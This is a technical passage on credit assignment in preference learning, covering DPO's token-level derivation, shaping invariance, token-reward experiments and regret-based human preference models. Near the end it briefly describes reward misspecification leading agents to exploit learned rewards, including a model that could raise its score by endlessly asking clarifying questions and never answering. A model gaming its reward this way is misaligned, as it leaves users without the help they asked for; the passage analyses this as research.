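The rewards from token $t$ onwards then add up to $r(x, y) - r(x, y_{<t})$, the final score minus the score of the text so far. At $\lambda = 1$ and without a discount, redistribution is therefore equivalent to subtracting a baseline that varies along the response. This leaves the average gradient and the best policy unchanged, so any gain must come from lower variance or an easier task for the critic. The size of the gain depends on whether a reward model trained on finished answers gives sensible scores to unfinished ones, and the collapse to 14.39 is a reason for caution.

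## Can DPO, derived for a single action, assign credit to tokens?

In principle, DPO can assign credit to tokens. Its loss was first derived for whole answers, but it also follows from treating each token as an action, and in a perfectly trained model each token's log-ratio equals its advantage. Models trained on real data fall well short of this. Their token scores contain some information about where an answer goes wrong, but they are poor at locating the exact error.

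### The derivation for a single action

For one prompt, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. It reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

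$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. DPO doesn't need it. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and since both answers have the same prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Writing the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

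$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l),$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the answer's log-ratio between $\pi_\theta$ and the reference policy.

### The derivation for tokens

Rafailov and colleagues reach the same loss from the token-level MDP. Suppose each token has a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and these rewards add up to the answer's score. The soft Bellman equation defines the prospects of a token as its own reward, plus a term for the reference policy, plus the value of the state it leads to:

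$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

The value is zero once the answer has ended. Everywhere else, the value and the best policy are

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s_t, a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}.$$

The equation is "soft" because the KL penalty replaces the usual maximum over actions with a smoother function. Substituting the first equation into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives an identity for each token:

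$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of the token under the best policy. Summing over the answer cancels every value except the first and the last, and the last is zero:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

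The first state is the prompt, so $V^*(s_1)$ is the same for both answers and cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, just as $Z(x)$ did. In fact, $V^*(s_1) = \beta \log Z(x)$. The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the answer, so the loss is again the DPO loss.

The second derivation therefore leaves training unchanged, but it shows what a DPO model's token probabilities mean once training reaches the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues also prove, by working backwards from the ends of answers, that every language model is the optimal policy for some token reward.

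### The conditions

The token derivation uses five conditions, and each removes a particular term.

| Condition | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers start from the same prompt | Cancels $V^*(s_1)$ | The difference in value between the prompts stays in the loss |
| Both answers run to their end | Makes the last value zero | The value of the unfinished text stays in the loss |
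| Deterministic transitions | Makes the next state in the Bellman equation the one that occurred | The log-ratios include luck |
| No discount | Makes neighbouring values cancel exactly | Token $t$ needs a weight of $\gamma^{t-1}$ in the loss |
| Additive reward | Lets the token rewards stand in for the answer's score | The sum no longer predicts the preference |

Text meets the third condition automatically. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) gives the term that remains when transitions are random, which is the difference between the expected value of each next state and the value of the state that occurred.

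Assuming that reward adds up over tokens is also a weak assumption for text, because the usual reward, which puts the whole score on the last token, already satisfies it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes a response's reward as a sum of token contributions in a proof about DPO. The more substantive assumption is that people compare answers by total reward rather than, for example, by regret.

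The identity for each token also holds only at the exact optimum. Reaching that optimum requires enough comparisons to determine the score of every answer, a network flexible enough to represent the best policy, and training that finds that policy.

### Why many token rewards fit the same preferences

Potential-based shaping, introduced above through the theorem of Ng and colleagues, adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each step's reward without changing the best policy. Conversely, for text, two token reward functions that give every complete answer the same total must differ by a term of this form.

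To see this, call the functions $r$ and $r'$, and define

$$\Phi(s_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \big( r'(s_k, a_k) - r(s_k, a_k) \big).$$

This definition gives each piece of text a single potential because only one sequence of tokens leads to it. In chess, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so the sum could have several values there. Adding one more token gives $r'(s_t, a_t) - r(s_t, a_t) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, which has the form of a shaping term. The potential is zero at the prompt because the sum is empty, and at the end because $r$ and $r'$ have equal totals.

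The two functions therefore have the same best policy. They also predict the same preferences, so no number of comparisons between complete answers can distinguish them. DPO's optimum is correct whichever function the raters had. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO's log-ratios can represent every token reward function up to a potential, so DPO loses no generality.

The same fact limits what we can infer from the log-ratios. In the earlier two-token example, A and B each had probability 1/2, and an answer scored 1 if its first token was A. With $\beta = 1$ and that policy as the reference, the best policy raises the probability of A at the first token to 0.731. The log-ratio is 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B at the first token, and zero at the second. DPO at its optimum puts all the credit on the first token, although the labels cover only complete answers. It would give the same log-ratios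 whether the underlying reward came with the first token or at the end.

Now suppose that an answer scores 1 only if both tokens are A. With the same reference policy, the log-ratios for the answer AA are 0.26 and 0.38. If the reference policy instead chose A 99% of the time after a first A, the log-ratios would be 0.38 and 0.006. The second token is still just as necessary, but it gets almost no credit because the reference policy would nearly always have chosen it. A log-ratio measures how much a token improved the answer's prospects relative to what the reference policy would have done. This is a sensible definition of credit, but not the only one, and it may not match which tokens a rater would mark as important.

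### What one comparison does to each token

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair of answers is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-u) \left( \sum_{t} g_t^{w} - \sum_{t} g_t^{l} \right),$$

where $g_t^w$ and $g_t^l$ are the gradients of the token log-probabilities in the preferred and the rejected answer. Every token in the preferred answer has the same weight, and every token in the rejected answer has the opposite weight.

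DPO does one kind of credit assignment automatically. The two answers about the blue sky begin with the same sentence, so the gradients of that sentence cancel exactly. REINFORCE, by contrast, pushes down the correct first sentence whenever it samples the bad answer. After the answers diverge, DPO pushes down the harmless words in "The sea then reflects that light" as hard as it pushes down "sea". To learn that "sea" was the mistake, the model has to generalise from other comparisons in which the harmless words appear in good answers.

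### Tests of DPO's token rewards

To test whether this happens, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, by DPO on Reddit summaries. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position". When they coloured each token by its log-ratio, the changed words stood out, while the scores of the other words hardly changed. Summaries of two more posts, with the false details "busted knee" and "iPhone", gave similar results.

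These examples show that DPO can learn to assign credit to tokens from labels on whole answers. However, the examples are few and qualitative, and planted factual errors are easier to spot than a weak argument or a misleading emphasis. Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion from another pair of answers. DPO gave the tokens nearly uniform rewards, with lower rewards for several wrong ones, but missed subtler differences.

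Rafailov and colleagues' second experiment used beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step instead of one. If the log-ratios are advantages, searching for the most probable text under a DPO model is equivalent to searching for high reward with an accurate value function. On 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial answers raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. Keeping more than five lowered the win rate again and made the summaries much longer, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. The result is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for token credit, because beam search can also improve language models that have had no preference training.

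Two years later, Nikulkov (2026) ran a larger test in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, training several kinds of reward model on the same comparisons. The test measured how often each model picked the better answer, first from the full answers and then from only the first half of each. One model, ImplicitPRM, uses DPO-style log-ratios as its scores. Another, TCRM, is Nikulkov's own method, which trains a reward model to predict its final score at every token. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

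| Base model | Part of answer | Ordinary reward model | DPO log-ratios | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | First half | 52.3 | 75.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Full | 86.5 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | First half | 52.0 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Full | 90.3 | 83.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | First half | 60.1 | 78.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | Full | 93.5 | 82.6 | 93.6 |

An ordinary reward model's accuracy is close to chance on half an answer, because its training uses only the score at the last token. The log-ratios do much better. The theory predicts this when the reward comes at the end, since the sum of the log-ratios up to some point should then equal the rise in value since the prompt. But the log-ratios are worse than the reward model at judging full answers, and they improve little as the model grows.

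ProcessBench tests credit assignment on units smaller than half an answer, by requiring a model to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. Nikulkov reports an average score (F1) of 43.2 for an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO-style log-ratios and 44.9 for TCRM, both trained only on whether final answers were correct. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, although an unknown part of the gap is due to its size. *SCAN* (2025) reports an average of 31.2 for EurusPRM, whose step scores are also implicit rewards. EurusPRM located the first error in 46.9% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems, but in only 21.9% of those to the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH.

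DPO's implicit reward is probably weaker on full answers because it is a log-ratio tied to particular words, so learning that one sentence is good need not raise the score of a paraphrase. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute the score from the network's internal representation of the answer. Both kinds can share the same data, loss and starting model, but the implicit ones relied more on superficial features of the tokens and generalised worse when the wording changed. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already found that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

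### Falling probabilities of preferred answers

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. Suppose training reduces the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, $u$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, even though the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely.

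Rafailov and colleagues reply that some decline is inevitable. For answers drawn from the reference policy, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy has changed. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers before DPO begins. Those answers then resemble typical samples from it, so their average implicit reward should fall. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, the average showed little trend and the implicit rewards of preferred answers stayed above zero.

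The bandit derivation gives another reason why a preferred answer can become less likely. At the optimum, an answer's implicit reward is $r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is at least the average score of the reference policy's answers. A preferred answer is only better than the one it was compared with, so it can still score below that average. If the average is 0.4, an answer that scores 0.2 should become less likely even if the rater preferred it to one that scored −0.3.

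Neither argument shows that the lost probability goes to better answers. Many policies produce the same differences on a limited set of comparisons, and some of them move probability to text that no rater has seen. Rafailov and colleagues accept that DPO can lower the probability of all its training data in favour of such extrapolated answers, and that this may cause overfitting.

The fall can be avoided in preference training more broadly. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) trains a model on estimated values instead of comparisons, and the implicit rewards of its preferred answers rose steadily. Its version for whole responses still outperformed DPO, and finer credit assignment can't explain that advantage because both methods treated the response as one unit.

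### The reward-generation gap

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises a second objection. DPO scores complete answers, whereas a model must choose each token before the later ones exist. The model is least certain near the beginning, and an early mistake affects everything after it. But the first tokens contribute only a few of what may be hundreds of terms in an answer's score, so a model can give the better answer a much higher score without favouring its opening words.

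This objection doesn't apply at the exact optimum. Stopping the sum in the token derivation after $k$ tokens gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{k+1}) = V^*(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{k} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

A policy that is optimal for complete answers is therefore optimal for beginnings of any length, provided that the comparison of beginnings includes the value of what may follow. Xiao and colleagues prove this, but they object that in real training, labels exist only for complete answers, and the model may fit those labels without getting the beginnings right.

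Their remedy, POET, cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one and keeps the original label. This breaks the condition that both answers be complete, so POET relies on the cut rarely reversing the preference. When the researchers had models complete the shortened answers, the original ranking held in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the data.

POET raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7% with Mistral-7B and from 16.9% to 28.4% with Llama-3-8B. Results were more mixed for models already trained to follow instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, it fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. The largest gain came in safety training, where the share of safe replies to harmful requests rose from 45.2% to 82.1% with Mistral-7B. This task suits the method especially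 well because a refusal usually begins with the first words.

It's less clear that better openings explain the gains, because POET also removes any difference in length between the answers, and DPO is sensitive to length. Xiao and colleagues compared POET with two methods that nearly separate these effects. SamPO addresses length by using a random subset of the tokens, with no emphasis on the opening. D²PO emphasises the opening by giving each token 2% less weight than the one before. SimPO, the other base method in the comparison, is a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and divides the log-probability by the answer's length. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B.

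| Modification | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| SamPO (random subset of tokens) | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| D²PO (more weight on early tokens) | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| POET (equal lengths) | 24.7 | 24.2 |

POET improves DPO by 11.8 points, but removing the effect of length without favouring the opening already improves it by 9.5. Most of POET's gain therefore looks like a correction for length rather than a repair of the reward-generation gap. SimPO already corrects for length, so POET's 4.2-point gain with SimPO is better evidence for the theory, although D²PO's poor result is evidence against it.

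POET lowered SimPO's score by 2.8 points in a setting where only 93.8% of rankings stayed the same after truncation. Xiao and colleagues warn against using it for tasks such as mathematics, where the decisive token may be the last one.

### Token-level DPO

Several methods change DPO so that it works explicitly with tokens. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced one of the first, TDPO. They too begin with the token-level MDP but arrive at a different loss, because they use the reference policy's values in place of the optimal ones. Each state then has its own partition function. The two answers pass through different states, so these functions don't cancel as $Z(x)$ does. Rewriting the preference model in terms of advantages removes them but leaves a new term:

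$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(u - \delta), \qquad \delta = \beta D(y_l) - \beta D(y_w).$$

Here $D(y)$ is the divergence of the trained policy's next-token distribution from the reference policy's, summed over the positions in an answer. The better version of the method, TDPO₂, halves $\delta$ and lets only the rejected answer's part of it influence the gradient. This counteracts DPO's tendency to drift fastest from the reference policy on rejected answers.

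On Anthropic's dialogue data with Pythia 2.8B, TDPO₂ reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and its answers were more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 compared with 3.2. The experiment doesn't isolate credit assignment, because the added term controls how far the policy drifts and contains no information about which tokens the rater liked. The advantage also seems to depend on the setting, since *TGDPO* (2025) tested TDPO with newer models and found that it performed very similarly to DPO.

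TGDPO uses an existing token reward to guide DPO, and the source of that reward made a large difference. In one setting, TGDPO scored 12.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with token rewards from a DPO model and 26.9 with rewards from a SimPO model.

### DPO rewards inside PPO

Zhong and colleagues use DPO's token rewards in PPO, which allows a cleaner test of them. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model by DPO, then runs PPO with that model's log-ratios as token rewards and adds a small reward model's score at the end of each response. With Llama-3-8B, RTO reached 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.5% for ordinary PPO, 17.4% for DPO and 20.1% for TDPO. It matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

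The most useful results come from versions that deliver the rewards at different times. The scores below are win rates, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| RTO, rewards at each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO's rewards, delivered at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards, all delivered at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
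| Token rewards, with their sum subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |

Each answer has the same total reward in all of the first three rows, so the theoretical optimum is the same and only the timing of the reward differs. Giving the reward earlier raised scores by 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard, which is good evidence that the token rewards help PPO with credit assignment.

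The fourth row removes the DPO reward from the total, leaving only the small reward model's score. This is potential-based shaping, with the sum of the log-ratios so far as the potential, and it did about as well as RTO. The benefit of the DPO rewards thus comes almost entirely from their timing. Shaping doesn't change the optimum, so even badly wrong token rewards could only slow learning. The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled, because that run used a reward model with 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion.

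### Weighting tokens during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, put credit into the DPO loss itself. Each token's log-ratio, $\hat r_t$, receives a weight $c_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \sum_t c_t^{w}\, \hat r_t^{w} - \sum_t c_t^{l}\, \hat r_t^{l} \right).$$

Their analysis treats each log-ratio as a noisy measurement of a true token reward. The noise in the total is smallest when each weight is proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of the noise. Neither quantity can be observed, so a small network sets the weights from the size of the log-ratio and the reference policy's uncertainty at that position. Greater uncertainty usually means more noise. The weights in each answer average 1.

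The weights change throughout training because the log-ratios do. In an ordinary DPO run, the tokens with the largest log-ratios early on overlapped by only 56% with those at the end. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that the high scores earlier researchers found on punctuation and line breaks may reflect an early stage of training. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (without the length correction) and Arena-Hard, and its score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded from 1 to 10.

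| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Weights fixed after the first steps | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

With preference labels from a different reward model, Se-DPO again scored highest on the first two benchmarks, with 47.2% and 42.6%, and again scored below DPO on MT-Bench. The gains were smaller on models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, where TGDPO scored highest in some of the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the lower scores on MT-Bench.

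The version with fixed weights shows that updating the weights matters, but not that the weights identify the right tokens. Giving more weight to tokens with large log-ratios also widens the difference between the two answers, which may act like a change in $\beta$. Comparing against weights shuffled among the tokens, or against a retuned $\beta$, would help separate these explanations.

Weighting tokens also removes DPO's invariance to reward shaping. In plain DPO, the potential terms cancel because every token has equal weight. When the weights differ, $\sum_t c_t\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big)$ no longer cancels, so two token reward functions that are equivalent in DPO lead to different losses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and adopt DPO's own log-ratios as a convention. They also acknowledge that the partition functions at each position don't cancel, which makes their loss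 an approximation. The same caution applies to *TLRS-DPO* (November 2026), which scores each token's risk from the same log-ratios. It treats a large value in a rejected answer as evidence that the model is too confident in poor text, but the log-ratio alone can't establish that the rater objected to that token.

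## What does a preference between two trajectories assume about their steps?

A method that assigns credit to individual steps must assume how the qualities of those steps combine into the rater's judgement, while a method that only scores whole answers needs no such assumption. Raters might add up the rewards along the way, judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available, or judge the whole in a way that no sum of separate scores can express. The first two assumptions give the same predictions for finished answers to one prompt, but they can give opposite predictions for unfinished ones. In experiments with short clips, the second fitted people's choices better than the first.

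### Summed reward and regret

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They modeled the rater's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, where a clip's score is the sum of a hidden reward for each step. They didn't discount the sum, which assumes that the rater doesn't care when in the clip something happens. The model also doesn't account for where a clip began or what is about to happen when it stops, although the clips usually began in different states.

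*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a car near a brick wall. In one clip the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses some reward, so summed reward favours the first clip even though that car is about to crash.

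They propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, the total shortfall of its actions from the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the largest total reward that an agent can expect from state $s$, here without a KL penalty. For a clip $\tau$ of $T$ steps with deterministic transitions, the values in the middle cancel and

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_1) - \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{T+1})\right).$$

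A clip without mistakes has a regret of zero, however bad its starting position. The two models can disagree completely, as in this invented example:

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 10 | 2 |
| Reward collected | 3 | 1 |
| Value at the end | 5 | 1 |
| Regret | 10 − (3 + 5) = 2 | 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 |

The agent in clip A starts in a good position but acts suboptimally, while the agent in clip B starts in a poor position and acts optimally. If raters compare summed reward, which is 3 for A and 1 for B, they pick A with probability $\sigma(3 - 1)$, or 88%. If they compare regret, which is 2 for A and 0 for B, they pick B with probability $\sigma(2 - 0)$, also 88%.

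*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) suggests a third score, the bootstrapped return. It adds the reward collected during the clip to the value the rater expects afterward, but doesn't subtract the value at the start. If the rater's expectations are correct, A scores 8 and B scores 2, so the rater nearly always picks A.

They object that regret requires the rater to understand the environment. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right, but wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. This person prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learning algorithm that uses the true layout and assumes the rater knows it too will infer that something on the left is valuable. The bootstrapped model learns the rater's expectations separately from the reward, so it can attribute the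 choice to a mistaken belief.

### Why finished answers hide the disagreement

Suppose two trajectories start in the same state $s_1$, have deterministic transitions and run to their end, where the remaining value is zero. Write $R(\tau)$ for the summed reward. Then

$$\text{regret}(\tau^2) - \text{regret}(\tau^1) = \big(V^*(s_1) - R(\tau^2)\big) - \big(V^*(s_1) - R(\tau^1)\big) = R(\tau^1) - R(\tau^2).$$

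The starting value cancels, and both models give the same probability for every comparison. The bootstrapped return also gives this probability, because there is no value left to add at the end. Two complete answers to one prompt meet all these conditions, so we can't tell which model the rater follows from such comparisons, however many we collect.

Summed reward and regret disagree again when a rater compares unfinished answers. If the only reward comes at the end, every unfinished answer has a summed reward of zero, so a rater who followed summed reward would have to choose at random between a promising draft and one with a fatal error in its first line. Regret takes the error into account because the error lowers the value of everything that may follow.

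Conversations raise the same difficulty even when each reply is complete. Suppose a user writes that a program is slow, and one reply guesses at the cause while another asks which part is slow. A rater may prefer the guess when considering only the immediate help, but prefer the question when considering how each reply affects the rest of the conversation.

The models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a winning lottery ticket gives a high summed reward, but it was a poor decision if the expected winnings were less than the price. The general form of regret adds up $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, which uses the expected result of each action instead of the one that occurred.

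Whether a rater compares trajectories by summed reward or by regret affects what a learner can find out. Knox and colleagues consider a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that either wins $W$ or loses 10, with equal probability. A perfectly consistent rater who follows summed reward ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether $W$ is 9 or 11. These rankings don't show whether $W$ exceeds 10, which it must for the gamble to be worth taking. A rater who follows regret prefers the safe option when $W$ is 9 and the gamble when $W$ is 11, even if the gamble loses. They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies, while comparisons based on summed reward may not. Some noise can help when the rater follows summed reward, because how often the rater picks each option then gives information about the size of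 the rewards.

Preferences between clips of equal length also can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step, because it changes both clips' totals by the same amount. But the constant can change what the agent should do. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal should hurry. If 2 points are added to every step, it gains 1 point per step instead and does best by never arriving. Comparisons between complete answers of different lengths don't have this problem, because the constant changes their totals by different amounts.

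### How people judged short clips

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move usually lost 1 or 2. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

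Regret predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made, so even regret left much unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, the change in value from the start to the end of a clip still correlated with people's choices, at 0.3 or more.

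The regret model also had an advantage in training when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, it produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

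Christiano and colleagues had earlier seen signs that raters look ahead when judging behaviour. In the racing game Enduro, their raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking a car, and the resulting agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm. They also found that longer clips were more informative than shorter ones, but less informative per frame. Very short clips were inefficient partly because raters needed time to understand the situation.

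How people judge also depends on what researchers ask them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used similar grids to try to move people towards one model or the other. Displaying each clip's summed reward or regret moved choices towards the displayed quantity, even though nobody told participants to use it (about 40 people per group). Teaching people to calculate either quantity also worked (10 people per group).

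Changing the wording of the question had a smaller effect. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making shifted them slightly towards regret, though not significantly with nine people per group. When people trained on one grid judged clips from another, only the summed-reward training carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was tiring, and note that untrained participants' choices already followed regret fairly closely.

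Training people to follow a preference model doesn't guarantee a better reward function. Participants trained to use summed reward did so more consistently than untrained participants, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to worse behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happened because summed reward doesn't determine the best policy.

All these experiments used games or simple simulations. They give good reason to doubt that people judge a clip only by adding up what happens in it, but they don't show how people weigh the opening, ending or length of a long text.

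### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Suppose raters judge by regret, but a developer fits the summed-reward model to their choices. Fitting produces step scores whose sums predict those choices. Regret is the negative of the summed advantages under the best policy, so these scores are advantages, which the developer then uses as rewards.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that mistaking advantages for rewards is harmless when the advantages are exact. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and all others have negative advantages, so an agent gets the highest possible total, zero, by taking the best action every time. The advantages are the original rewards after potential-based shaping, so they can also make learning faster.

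Estimated advantages are less safe to use as rewards than exact ones. If the estimates for the steps of a loop add up to +0.1 instead of zero or less, an agent can go round it 100 times and collect a reward of 10, so it has a reason never to finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has a reason to finish even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared using estimated advantages as rewards with choosing the action that has the highest estimated advantage. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75. Adding imaginary steps with zero reward after the end of each episode reduced the error but didn't remove it.

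*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more serious failure, in which the learner recovers value instead of reward. In its example, an agent must pass through a preparatory state, with a reward of −1, to reach a valuable goal. Afterwards it returns to a waiting state that takes a long time to leave. A rater who looks ahead prefers moves into the preparatory state. If the learned reward depends only on the state, and the data compare single moves from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the state's value plus a constant. The trained agent then stays in the preparatory state and receives −1 at every step, which is the worst possible policy.

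The two results differ because an advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is leaving. The agent therefore gets no reward for staying in a promising position. When the value itself is the reward, the agent gets credit for the same prospects again at every step.

Comparisons between replies to the same conversation $s$ fix the replies' scores only up to a constant $c(s)$, so they can't rule out values of $c(s)$ that reward harmful behaviour. The constant doesn't matter if training only compares replies to the same conversation. But if training adds scores across turns, the model can raise its total by steering towards conversations with a high $c(s)$. For example, a model rewarded for good clarifying questions might keep asking them and never answer.

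### Learning a policy directly from regret

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid these errors by never learning a separate reward. In reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness of weight $\alpha$, the advantage of an action under the best policy equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. Substituting this into the regret model gives the loss of contrastive preference learning (CPL), shown here without a discount:

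$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha \sum_{t \in \tau^w} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{t \in \tau^l} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right).$$

Here $\tau^w$ is the preferred clip and $\tau^l$ the rejected one. Since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, training can't raise every action's score by a constant. If a KL penalty replaces the bonus, each log-probability becomes a log-ratio to the reference policy. DPO is then the special case in which each clip is a single action and both start in the same state.

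The derivation from regret doesn't need a shared prompt or finished answers, as the token derivation of DPO does, because regret is already a sum of advantages, with no start or end values to remove. If raters judge by regret, the same kind of loss is therefore valid for unfinished clips from different starting points, and for environments with random transitions.

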